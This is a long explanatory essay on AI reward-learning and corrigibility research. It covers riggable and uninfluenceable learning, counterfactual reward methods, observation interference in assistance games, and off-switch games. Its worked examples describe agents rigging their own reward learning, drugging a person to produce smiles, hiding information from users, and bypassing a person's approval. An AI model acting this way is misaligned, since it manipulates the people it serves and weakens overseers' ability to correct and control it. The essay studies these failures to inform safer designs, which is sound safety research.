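| heads / heads | $\tfrac12 R_{\text{white}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tails / tails | $\tfrac12 R_{\text{white}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads / tails | $\tfrac32 R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| tails / heads | $\tfrac32 R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12 R_{\text{white}}$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The first two rows describe an ordinary coin, whose outcome doesn't depend on what the agent does to its rewards. In both, the reward is 0.5 whoever wins. The result of the game affects the reward only in the last two rows, where the coin's outcome depends on the swap.

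Suppose the agent swaps and the coin lands heads, so it plays white. It is in the first row or the last. The reward functions in those rows average to $R_{\text{black}}$, so it tries to lose. With the odds used earlier, it loses 98% of the time. It gets 0.5 in the first row and an average of 0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.46 in the last, or 0.98 overall. Leaving the rewards alone is worth 0.6. Both values match the original nominal values, so the agent still swaps, and the intended value is still 0.02.

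The designers might object that a coin almost certainly doesn't respond to the swap. If they give the last two rows a combined probability of $c$ instead of one half, and keep the even mixture for an ordinary coin, the third row becomes

$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{white}} + R_{\text{black}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2c}\big(R_{\text{white}} - R_{\text{black}}\big).$$

At $c = 0.01$ the weights are 50.5 and −49.5. The less plausible the strange worlds are, the larger the rewards in them must be, and at $c = 0$ no solution exists.

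The equivalence therefore doesn't make the behaviour safe. It shows that an agent that reverses its task can be described as learning a fact about the world, if the description may include environments nobody considers possible and reward functions nobody wanted. To rule out this reversal, designers have to require that the learning process be uninfluenceable over the environments they consider possible, with a table of rewards they would endorse.

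### The reward that would have been learned

Armstrong and colleagues offer a construction that turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They introduce it with three instructions about an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function was. If it is told to maximise whatever someone will write there in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. The third instruction is to maximise what someone would have written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

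To generalise this, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$. For each environment $\mu$, they work out which histories the default would have produced and what the original process would have learned from them:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n).$$

This is a table of the kind that defines an uninfluenceable process. The agent's real history enters only through its beliefs about $\mu$.

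The household robot could toss a coin instead of waiting for its owner. If the default is to wait, the resulting reward-learning process counts only the owner's answer, so the robot has no reason to toss an independent coin. If the owner left a note that the robot can read in one step, the nominal and intended values of reading it are both 9.

In the chess example, if the default is to leave the rewards alone, the agent is rewarded for a win by whichever side the undisturbed coin would have given it. With an ordinary coin, a swap no longer changes anything, and the agent plays to win.

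Both results depend on the agent's model of what would have happened. If the robot wrongly believes that the coin agrees with the owner 90% of the time, it values a toss at 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and tosses the coin. Records of past runs can't correct this belief. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a similar limit. Its method trains agents to ignore the effects their actions have through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences, and the paper includes counterfactual reward learning as a case of this. When a task lasts more than one time step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantities the method needs, so designers have to add assumptions or use a simulator.

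### What the default policy decides

A default policy can be a poor way to act. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half of the people who arrive are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two-thirds of the time. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses 1 each time it asks to see an ID. Humans check 1% of people, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake.

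This robot gives everyone a wristband. By our calculation, giving one to someone who looks too young is worth about 0.99, and refusing is worth 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace "has a wristband" in the drinks reward with "would have had a wristband if the robot always checked IDs". Always checking IDs would earn the robot an average reward of −1, but it works well as a standard for what to learn because it makes the reward depend on the person's age. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

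The robot still doesn't check IDs. Serving someone who looks old enough has an expected reward of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Checking first would raise this to ⅔, but the penalty for checking is 1. About a third of the people the robot serves are therefore under age. The counterfactual removes the robot's reason to tamper with the wristbands, but it doesn't correct the designers' mistake of setting the penalty for checking too high.

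A different default can make the robot or the child learn something else entirely. If the household robot's default is to toss the coin, its reward function is whichever one the coin would select, and it still tosses the coin as it did before the repair. If the default is to stay switched off, the owner may never give an instruction, so the process has nothing to learn.

In the gridworld with two parents, the default was to walk to the mother. If the default instead tosses a coin to choose a parent, the agent asks neither, though this default might look fairer. Under it, the child's reward function is an even mixture of the two careers when the parents disagree. Hearing "doctor" from the father lowers the weight on banking only to ¼, so the money is still worth 2.5 against 0.75 for the stethoscope. The agent would go for the money whatever he said, so visiting him is worth 4.7, less than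 the 4.9 from going straight for the money.

In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggested another default, the policy of an agent that tries only to learn, not to maximise anything. He said the challenge is to define such an agent. Nobody would need to run this agent, so it could do no direct harm. But if it would have badgered people for answers, the real agent would pursue whatever they would have said under that pressure.

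Using a world without the agent as the default also has problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a similar approach, which scores each moment by the reward function the person would have held at that time if the system had done nothing. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. Left alone, he would keep this ambition, so an assistant scored this way pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per time step. The assistant couldn't change the reward function it was judged by, but it still had a reason to act in a way that changed Derek.

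This standard also gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences beyond what they would have reached alone, which may be what a tutor or therapist is for. Carroll and colleagues tried forbidding any change to how a person's preferences would naturally develop. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing. They compared eight objectives, and each either led to undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

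An agent with no reason to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation system where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to influence preferences slowed the drift without meaningful harm to accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that such methods provide safety only when the protected part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it.

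Proposals for AI systems that only make predictions use a similar approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends asking such a system how likely an event would be if its answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. If that assumption contradicts the training data, any answer could count as valid, so the proposal adds a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) extends the idea to training by barring developers from choosing between versions of a predictor based on their accuracy after release, since that could favour versions that steer events toward their own predictions. Developers may use later events only as ordinary data for a new training run.

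### Learning directly or by counterfactual

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares counterfactual learning with a second uninfluenceable design, called direct learning. The paper introduces both with the definition of unriggable, but they also meet the stricter condition of being uninfluenceable. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and anything the user provides as evidence about it.

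The test case is a grid where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. If a direct learner trusts the user, it visits them as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. A counterfactual learner can predict the correction and start collecting diamonds without a visit if its default is to go to the user and stay there. If its default is to walk around the user, it would collect rocks.

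Everitt and colleagues show that under certain assumptions, both designs give the agent no reason to affect the user's input except to make it more informative. These assumptions include that the input has no side effects on the rest of the world and that it tells the agent nothing useful except about the reward function. They acknowledge that even this motive can be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn faster.

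The designs fail in different ways. A direct learner needs a rule for how likely each piece of input is under each intended reward function. The designers have to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so can't learn the rule from data. They often assume that the user acts more or less rationally, which may not hold for input that the agent has tampered with. A counterfactual learner can instead learn how users form their instructions, provided they form them the same way in the real world and under the default.

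Its corresponding weakness is that it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that the counterfactual is no use if people are meant to control their concert robot in the actual world. If a manager took a wristband away from a drunk adult, the robot would still count that person as someone to serve.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a different method for such cases. In their example, the reward for a drink counts only if a human has checked the person's ID, which happens to a random 1% of people. The robot can't control or predict who is checked, so it treats everyone as someone who might be. More generally, an agent of this type follows the reward function people chose, once they have settled the relevant event and the agent can no longer change it.

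### Correcting the average

The other repair that Armstrong and colleagues describe keeps the learning process and adds a correction to cancel any expected shift. *The best value indifference method (so far)* presents an earlier version of this repair, which measures how much each action biases the learning and uses that amount as the correction.

The designers again pick a default policy and start from the mixture $e(h_0)$ that it would produce on average. They then work forward from the shortest histories. After history $h$ and action $a$, they add

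$$T(ha) = e(h) - \sum_o P(o \mid ha)\, e(hao)$$

to whichever reward function the process selects. Here $e(h)$ is the corrected mixture so far, and the sum is the average mixture that the uncorrected process would reach after $a$ if the agent then followed the default. The correction makes up the difference, so no action changes the expected mixture, and the process is unriggable.

We can apply this to the child who has read its parents' diaries and knows that the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.9 and the father with probability 0.3. If the designers also know these odds and make asking the father the default, the target mixture is $0.3R_B + 0.7R_D$, so the correction for asking the mother is $-0.6R_B + 0.6R_D$. If she says "banker", the child's reward function is $0.4R_B + 0.6R_D$, worth 4.6. If she says "doctor", it is $1.6R_D - 0.6R_B$, worth −4.4. The average is 0.9 × 4.6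 − 0.1 × 4.4 = 3.7, the same as for asking the father, so the child no longer has a reason to prefer asking its mother.

But after she says "doctor", the child works against banking. It would give up 1 unit of the doctor reward, worth 1.6 to it, to prevent 3 units of the banker reward, which would lower its total reward by 1.8. Designers who were unsure which career was right would hardly want an agent that destroys one kind of success for the sake of the other. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the corrected functions can lie outside the ordinary mixtures of the candidates, and give an example with weights of 3/2 and −1/2.

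The correction also does not prevent manipulation that was already possible under unriggability. In the chess example, the expected mixture is the same with and without the swap, so $T$ is zero for both actions and the agent still swaps. For the same reason, the household robot still tosses its coin, and the child with four equally likely environments still asks the nearer parent.

### Uninfluenceable and wrong

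An uninfluenceable process can learn the wrong fact, as the rules "ask the infant" and "do the opposite" showed. *Reward function learning* adds that a process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable. The table compares uninfluenceable processes in the gridworld when all four combinations of answers are equally likely and the designers want the mother's answer.

| The reward function is | Best policy | Nominal value | Intended value |
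|---|---|---|---|
| what the mother would say | visit the mother | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| what the father would say | visit the father | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| the opposite of what the mother would say | visit the mother | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| always banker | go straight for the money | 9.9 | 4.9 |

In the first and third rows, the nominal value is the same and the agent visits the same person for the same reason. The process that learns nothing has the highest nominal value. Designers therefore can't choose between uninfluenceable processes by how well an agent scores under them. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls preference learning "not well-grounded", so someone has to specify how facts about the world bear on preferences.

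Specifying the process may be difficult even when the idea is simple. Armstrong and colleagues note that if the process is "ask a parent", the designers have to define both "ask" and "parent". For instance, a loose definition might let the agent count a recording of the mother's voice.

They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance. *Reward function learning* extends the warning to anything that relies on human feedback, but suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits, and that researchers should try to measure and control it. Armstrong and colleagues similarly leave open whether "almost unriggable" processes could be easier to specify and change.

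Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to let the user replace the learning process later. The agent uses an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever replace it. It then has no reason to resist or encourage a replacement, and if the learning goes wrong, the user can switch to a process that outputs the reward function currently installed. But the agent also won't prepare for the switch. If its reward function changes from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, it may already have filled the goal area with rocks that it then has to clear away.

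## Control over observations that remains when the reward cannot be influenced

An agent that cannot change its reward function can still change what the function measures, which may include people. One reader of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues raised this objection using a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles during the episode. If the learning process gives this function probability 1 after every history, the process is uninfluenceable, because no action can change its output. But the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that makes her smile.

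### What the definitions leave to the designers

Suppose a day of useful help brings 20 smiles and the drug brings 500. The probability of the reward function never changes, so the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner with a bad reward function.

The example also works if the agent starts out uncertain about the reward. Suppose it has to find out whether the mother's or the father's smiles count, and somebody settled this before the episode began. The learning process is still uninfluenceable, so the agent will investigate without biasing the answer and then drug the parent whose smiles count.

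The definitions cover whether an agent can change which reward function applies to it. They rule out the chess swap and the coin toss, but they don't restrict what the agent does to score well under that function. *Learning and manipulating learning* deliberately separates the two problems, on the view that "how to learn" comes before "what to learn". The reader is right that the property doesn't produce the effects its name suggests, but goes too far in concluding that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end.

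Replacing smiles with a better measure would help, but any reward that depends on a person's state or choices gives the agent a reason to act on that person. The reader suggested representing the teacher's mind as a separate part of the environment and adding constraints on it, as some causal models do. The reader also worried that designers might make the reward unriggable only by assuming that it is. If the agent can influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out is wrong about the world and might lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour, though the reader had found no clear example.

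### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

Assistance games remove the bad measure altogether. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the assistant has to learn about it from the person's actions. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected reward.

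The unknown part of the reward function is a parameter $\theta$ that nature fixes at the start. An assistant that updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes's rule can only discover its value, so the assistant's learning is uninfluenceable. The assistant also has no goal of its own to pursue at the person's expense.

Finding an optimal pair is intractable in general, but approximate solutions exist for fairly large games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help with building in a version of Minecraft. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this version has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that didn't help at all, so the researchers extended AlphaZero, a method that combines learning with planning ahead.

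In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They call an action observation-interfering if the assistant has another action that would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but leave the person better informed, whatever she does.

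"Better informed" has a precise meaning here. One signal is at least as informative as a second if someone who receives the first could produce the second by adding noise, without knowing the true state. In symbols, a single random function $F$ turns a draw from $P(\cdot \mid s)$ into a draw from $\hat P(\cdot \mid s)$ for every state $s$. The first signal is strictly more informative if, in addition, no such function turns the second into the first.

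In some games the assistant volunteers information. In one, it tries to install a program on a machine that isn't keeping a log, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the expected reward of running it is −½, so she doesn't. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, for an expected reward of ½. The assistant therefore has a reason to reveal its own errors. In the example from Lang and colleagues, training on human feedback could instead reward hiding them.

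### Hiding the versions that will not work

The assistant may interfere when it knows something it can't tell the person. In the main example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks her computer which versions of CUDA, a package for computing on graphics processors, she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. She sees the list of available versions, while the assistant sees which versions are compatible. The assistant can remove any entries from the list before she reads it. The reward is 1 if she installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise.

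The assistant does best by removing the incompatible versions. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person choosing from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, while a person choosing from the filtered list always succeeds, even if she doesn't know the assistant has changed it. Each removal counts as interference because the assistant could have left the entry in place, yet every optimal policy pair in this game requires some removals.

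Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to interfere with the person's observations if it has no private information, meaning that she could work out everything it observes from what she observes. She could then add any useful noise to her own observations, so the assistant loses nothing by leaving them alone. Interference is also unnecessary if the assistant can freely tell her everything it sees. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

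### Uncertain but not misled

Interference makes the person less certain, but Emmons and colleagues show that her beliefs can remain calibrated, so that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. This holds if she knows the assistant's policy, because she can then treat the interference as part of the environment and update by Bayes's rule. It also holds if the assistant changes its policy between rounds and she knows the rule for the changes, or if she starts with calibrated beliefs about which policy it follows. They therefore call the behaviour interference rather than deception.

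Suppose each version is available with probability 0.8 and compatible with probability 0.5, independently. A version is missing from the filtered list if it is unavailable (probability 0.2) or available but incompatible (probability 0.4). Someone who knows the policy correctly gives a missing version a probability of 0.4/0.6 = ⅔ of being available. With the full list, she would have been certain whether it was available. Her average belief is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

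Someone who takes the list at face value thinks that every missing version is unavailable. Her average belief is 0.4 and she is wrong about many versions, but she installs one that works. Testing her beliefs for conservation would flag the interference even though it helped her, but the same test would pass the prosecutor's investigation, which was of no use to the judge.

Knowing the policy is a demanding condition. Lang and colleagues needed a similar condition to show that an evaluator's errors average out, and they considered it unrealistic. Knowing the policy is easier for a filter with one published rule than for an assistant whose behaviour was learned in training.

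### Why information still has no negative value

The CUDA example is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never hurts a Bayesian who acts alone, even though the person does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues explain why by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Removing an entry, considered alone, destroys information. But if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that the remaining ones are compatible, which she could not infer from the full list.

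They therefore define a second kind of interference, in which another policy for the same step would have had the same effects and left the person better informed, given that she knows the policy. The filter doesn't interfere in this sense. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal policy pair without such interference, which extends the classic result from one decision-maker to a cooperating pair. The proof again relies on the person's ability to discard information. If a more informative policy exists, the assistant can adopt it, and the person can add noise to what she sees so that she acts as before.

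The wider definition also covers physical acts. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, it could show the person this by trying the handle in front of her, without changing anything else. Not trying the handle can therefore count as interference, even though the assistant has not touched anything she sees.

### Asking a question by showing a false choice

The theorem guarantees that some optimal pair avoids interference, but the person's part in that pair may be implausible. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with someone choosing between two computers for a job. She has a strong preference between machines with graphics processors and machines with ordinary ones, and a weak preference between two brands of ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a type of machine for her.

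Suppose both computers on offer have ordinary processors. If the assistant shows them as they are, she picks her favourite brand, worth 1. The assistant learns nothing about which type she prefers, so it has to guess later, when the right type is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead makes one computer look like a graphics machine, it learns from her choice which type she prefers. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, so the expected total is ½ + 10 = 10.5.

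She could get the same 10.5 without interference by using her choice as a code, taking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. But she would have to ignore which of the two computers she wants, and both sides would have to agree on the code beforehand. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the point that what an assistant learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done otherwise. Codes can be valuable where people will use them. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods whose total shortfall over $T$ rounds, measured against about 63% of the best achievable reward, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If both sides agree on a code that maps human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

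This motive for interference disappears if the person is willing to play her part in such a code, or if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. For the second result, Emmons and colleagues assume free channels in both directions, so the assistant doesn't need to interfere to pass on its own information either. They answer the objection that the assistant should just ask by pointing out that asking before each of many decisions would be a burden.

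Unlike the filtered list, the false display interferes even when we consider the whole policy, and it can mislead the person about what she is choosing. It helps her only because the later decision matters ten times as much as the present one. If the later decision were worth less than 1, showing the computers as they are would be better.

### Sparing the person a harder decision

An assistant can also have a reason to withhold information from someone who makes mistakes, even if neither knows anything the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of error, which Freedman and colleagues applied to teachers. In this model, a person with a higher $\beta$ makes fewer mistakes, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

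In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. If she sees only the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

With the summary and $\beta = 1$, she is choosing between 4 and 0 and chooses wrongly 1.8% of the time, so she gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses wrongly 0.1% of the time when the better setting is worth 7 and 27% of the time when it is worth 1, so she gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore shows her the summary.

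Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. The manual does worse because it sometimes tells her that little is at stake, and in the model she then chooses less carefully. This depends on how error-prone she is, and by our calculation the manual is better when $\beta$ is below about 0.77. Close to $\beta = 0$ her choices are nearly random, and Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information can't reduce her expected utility there. The summary's advantage also shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows. Someone who always chose the better setting would do equally well with either page, so the incentive would disappear.

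### How much an assistant should hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which interference both conveys and destroys information. A person chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its utility is their sum. The person sees one attribute of every product and chooses according to the Boltzmann model, considering only that attribute. The assistant sees the other attribute for some products and may hide up to four products so that the person won't choose them. For a fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best to hide those with the lowest values on the attribute it sees, counting values it can't see as 0.5.

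The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They first let the assistant see two attributes and varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, it had to weigh the information it gave her by hiding products against what hiding them took away. The researchers then varied the number of attributes the assistant could see from zero to five. An assistant that saw none lowered the reward with every product it hid. As the assistant saw more attributes, the best number of products to hide rose, up to a limit.

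We can calculate the expected rewards exactly for a person who always picks the highest visible value and for one who picks at random.

| Products hidden | Careful person, assistant sees 0 | Careful person, assistant sees 2 | Careful person, assistant sees 5 | Random person, assistant sees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
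| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

With a careful person, even an assistant that sees all five attributes gains only about 6%, and it can lose more than that by hiding too many products. An assistant that underestimates her is the bigger danger. If it sees two attributes and treats a careful person's choices as random, it hides four products and lowers her expected reward from 1.33 to 1.21.

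In all of these cases the assistant interferes for the person's benefit, because it has no other goal. Someone watching its actions couldn't confirm this, because an assistant that removed CUDA versions to steer the person towards one its developer preferred would also produce a shortened list. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let people override the interference.

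### When the assistant doesn't wait for approval

An assistant can also act without letting the person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot considering an action worth $U$ to a person. Only the person knows $U$. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

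A rational person allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It beats the better of them by

$$\min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

For the household robot that could shred papers, this again gives 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive.

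The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the person being a good judge. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that deferring is never optimal when the robot has no uncertainty and the person makes random errors. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

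The original off-switch game also assumes the person has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose reward it shares.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that suits either the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

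| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and stops it. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and allows it. The overall value is 1.

The optimal assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, and the person makes the same choices as before. Legacy code contributes (3 − 1)/4 = ½ and modern code 5/4, for a total of 7/4. The assistant doesn't ask about legacy code because she would make the wrong decision without knowing that it was legacy code. But in a quarter of all cases, it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known both facts.

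Garber and colleagues show that the problem does not arise when one party's observations add nothing to the other's. If the assistant's observations add nothing to hers, it can always wait without losing reward, even if she doesn't know everything. If hers add nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to wait. In the file example, an assistant that could tell her the type of code could always wait, and the value would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

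### Better-informed people may get less say

Telling the person more does not always make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show this with an example that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person sees only the first digit of the version number. The best assistant always waits for her decision. The person stops the code if the digit is 1, since the average payoff is then −¾, and allows it if the digit is 2. The value is ⅓ × 3 = 1.

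If she sees the whole number, the best assistant waits only with code B and runs code A without asking. She knows that a request means code B, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two. Code B contributes (3 + 3)/6 = 1 and code A contributes (1 − 2 + 3)/6 = ⅓, for a total of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited.

With the extra digit, the code can run in every case except the one worth −5, but only if a request carries a message. If the assistant asked about both types of code, a request would no longer carry that message. Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

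Garber and colleagues argue that less deference is a concern even though these policies maximise the person's expected payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. The smile example is an extreme case. An assistant that bypasses her because it has the wrong function also removes her chance to notice the error.

People may also miss what a request implies. If the person ignores what the assistant's waiting implies, better information can even lower the payoff, so the assistant has a reason to keep her less informed. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a related failure. A warehouse robot wants to pick up an item quickly, which is worth 430 to its operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot has found a broken bracket. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects 0.7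 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it proceed.

Asking carries a penalty of 100. If she treats the request as uninformative, asking changes nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it. Without that understanding, she would intervene only if she already thought a hazard was more than 34% likely. Over repeated rounds, she may come to expect hazards, either because accidents happen or because the robot accepts the penalty for asking in order to warn her about later rounds.

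### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deferring to the person a goal in itself. The assistant has five goals, from highest to lowest priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for failing to defer. The assistant therefore defers however the information is divided, which removes the effects on deference that Garber and colleagues found.

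If the assistant in the two-version file example had to wait in silence, this rule would lower the value from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi also lets the assistant send messages, and always waiting is worth 2 if the assistant can report the type of code. The rule lowers the value only when the assistant can't explain enough for the person to decide well.

Nayebi also proves that an assistant can always defer and still do harm on average, or do good on average without deferring. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average.

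Her expectation depends on what the assistant tells her. The assistant satisfies the truthfulness goal if everything it says is true, so it can choose which facts to mention. If its task goal is her own reward, it will choose the facts that help her decide. If its task goal is to make her smile, it can wait for her approval every time and mention only the facts that will lead her to approve.
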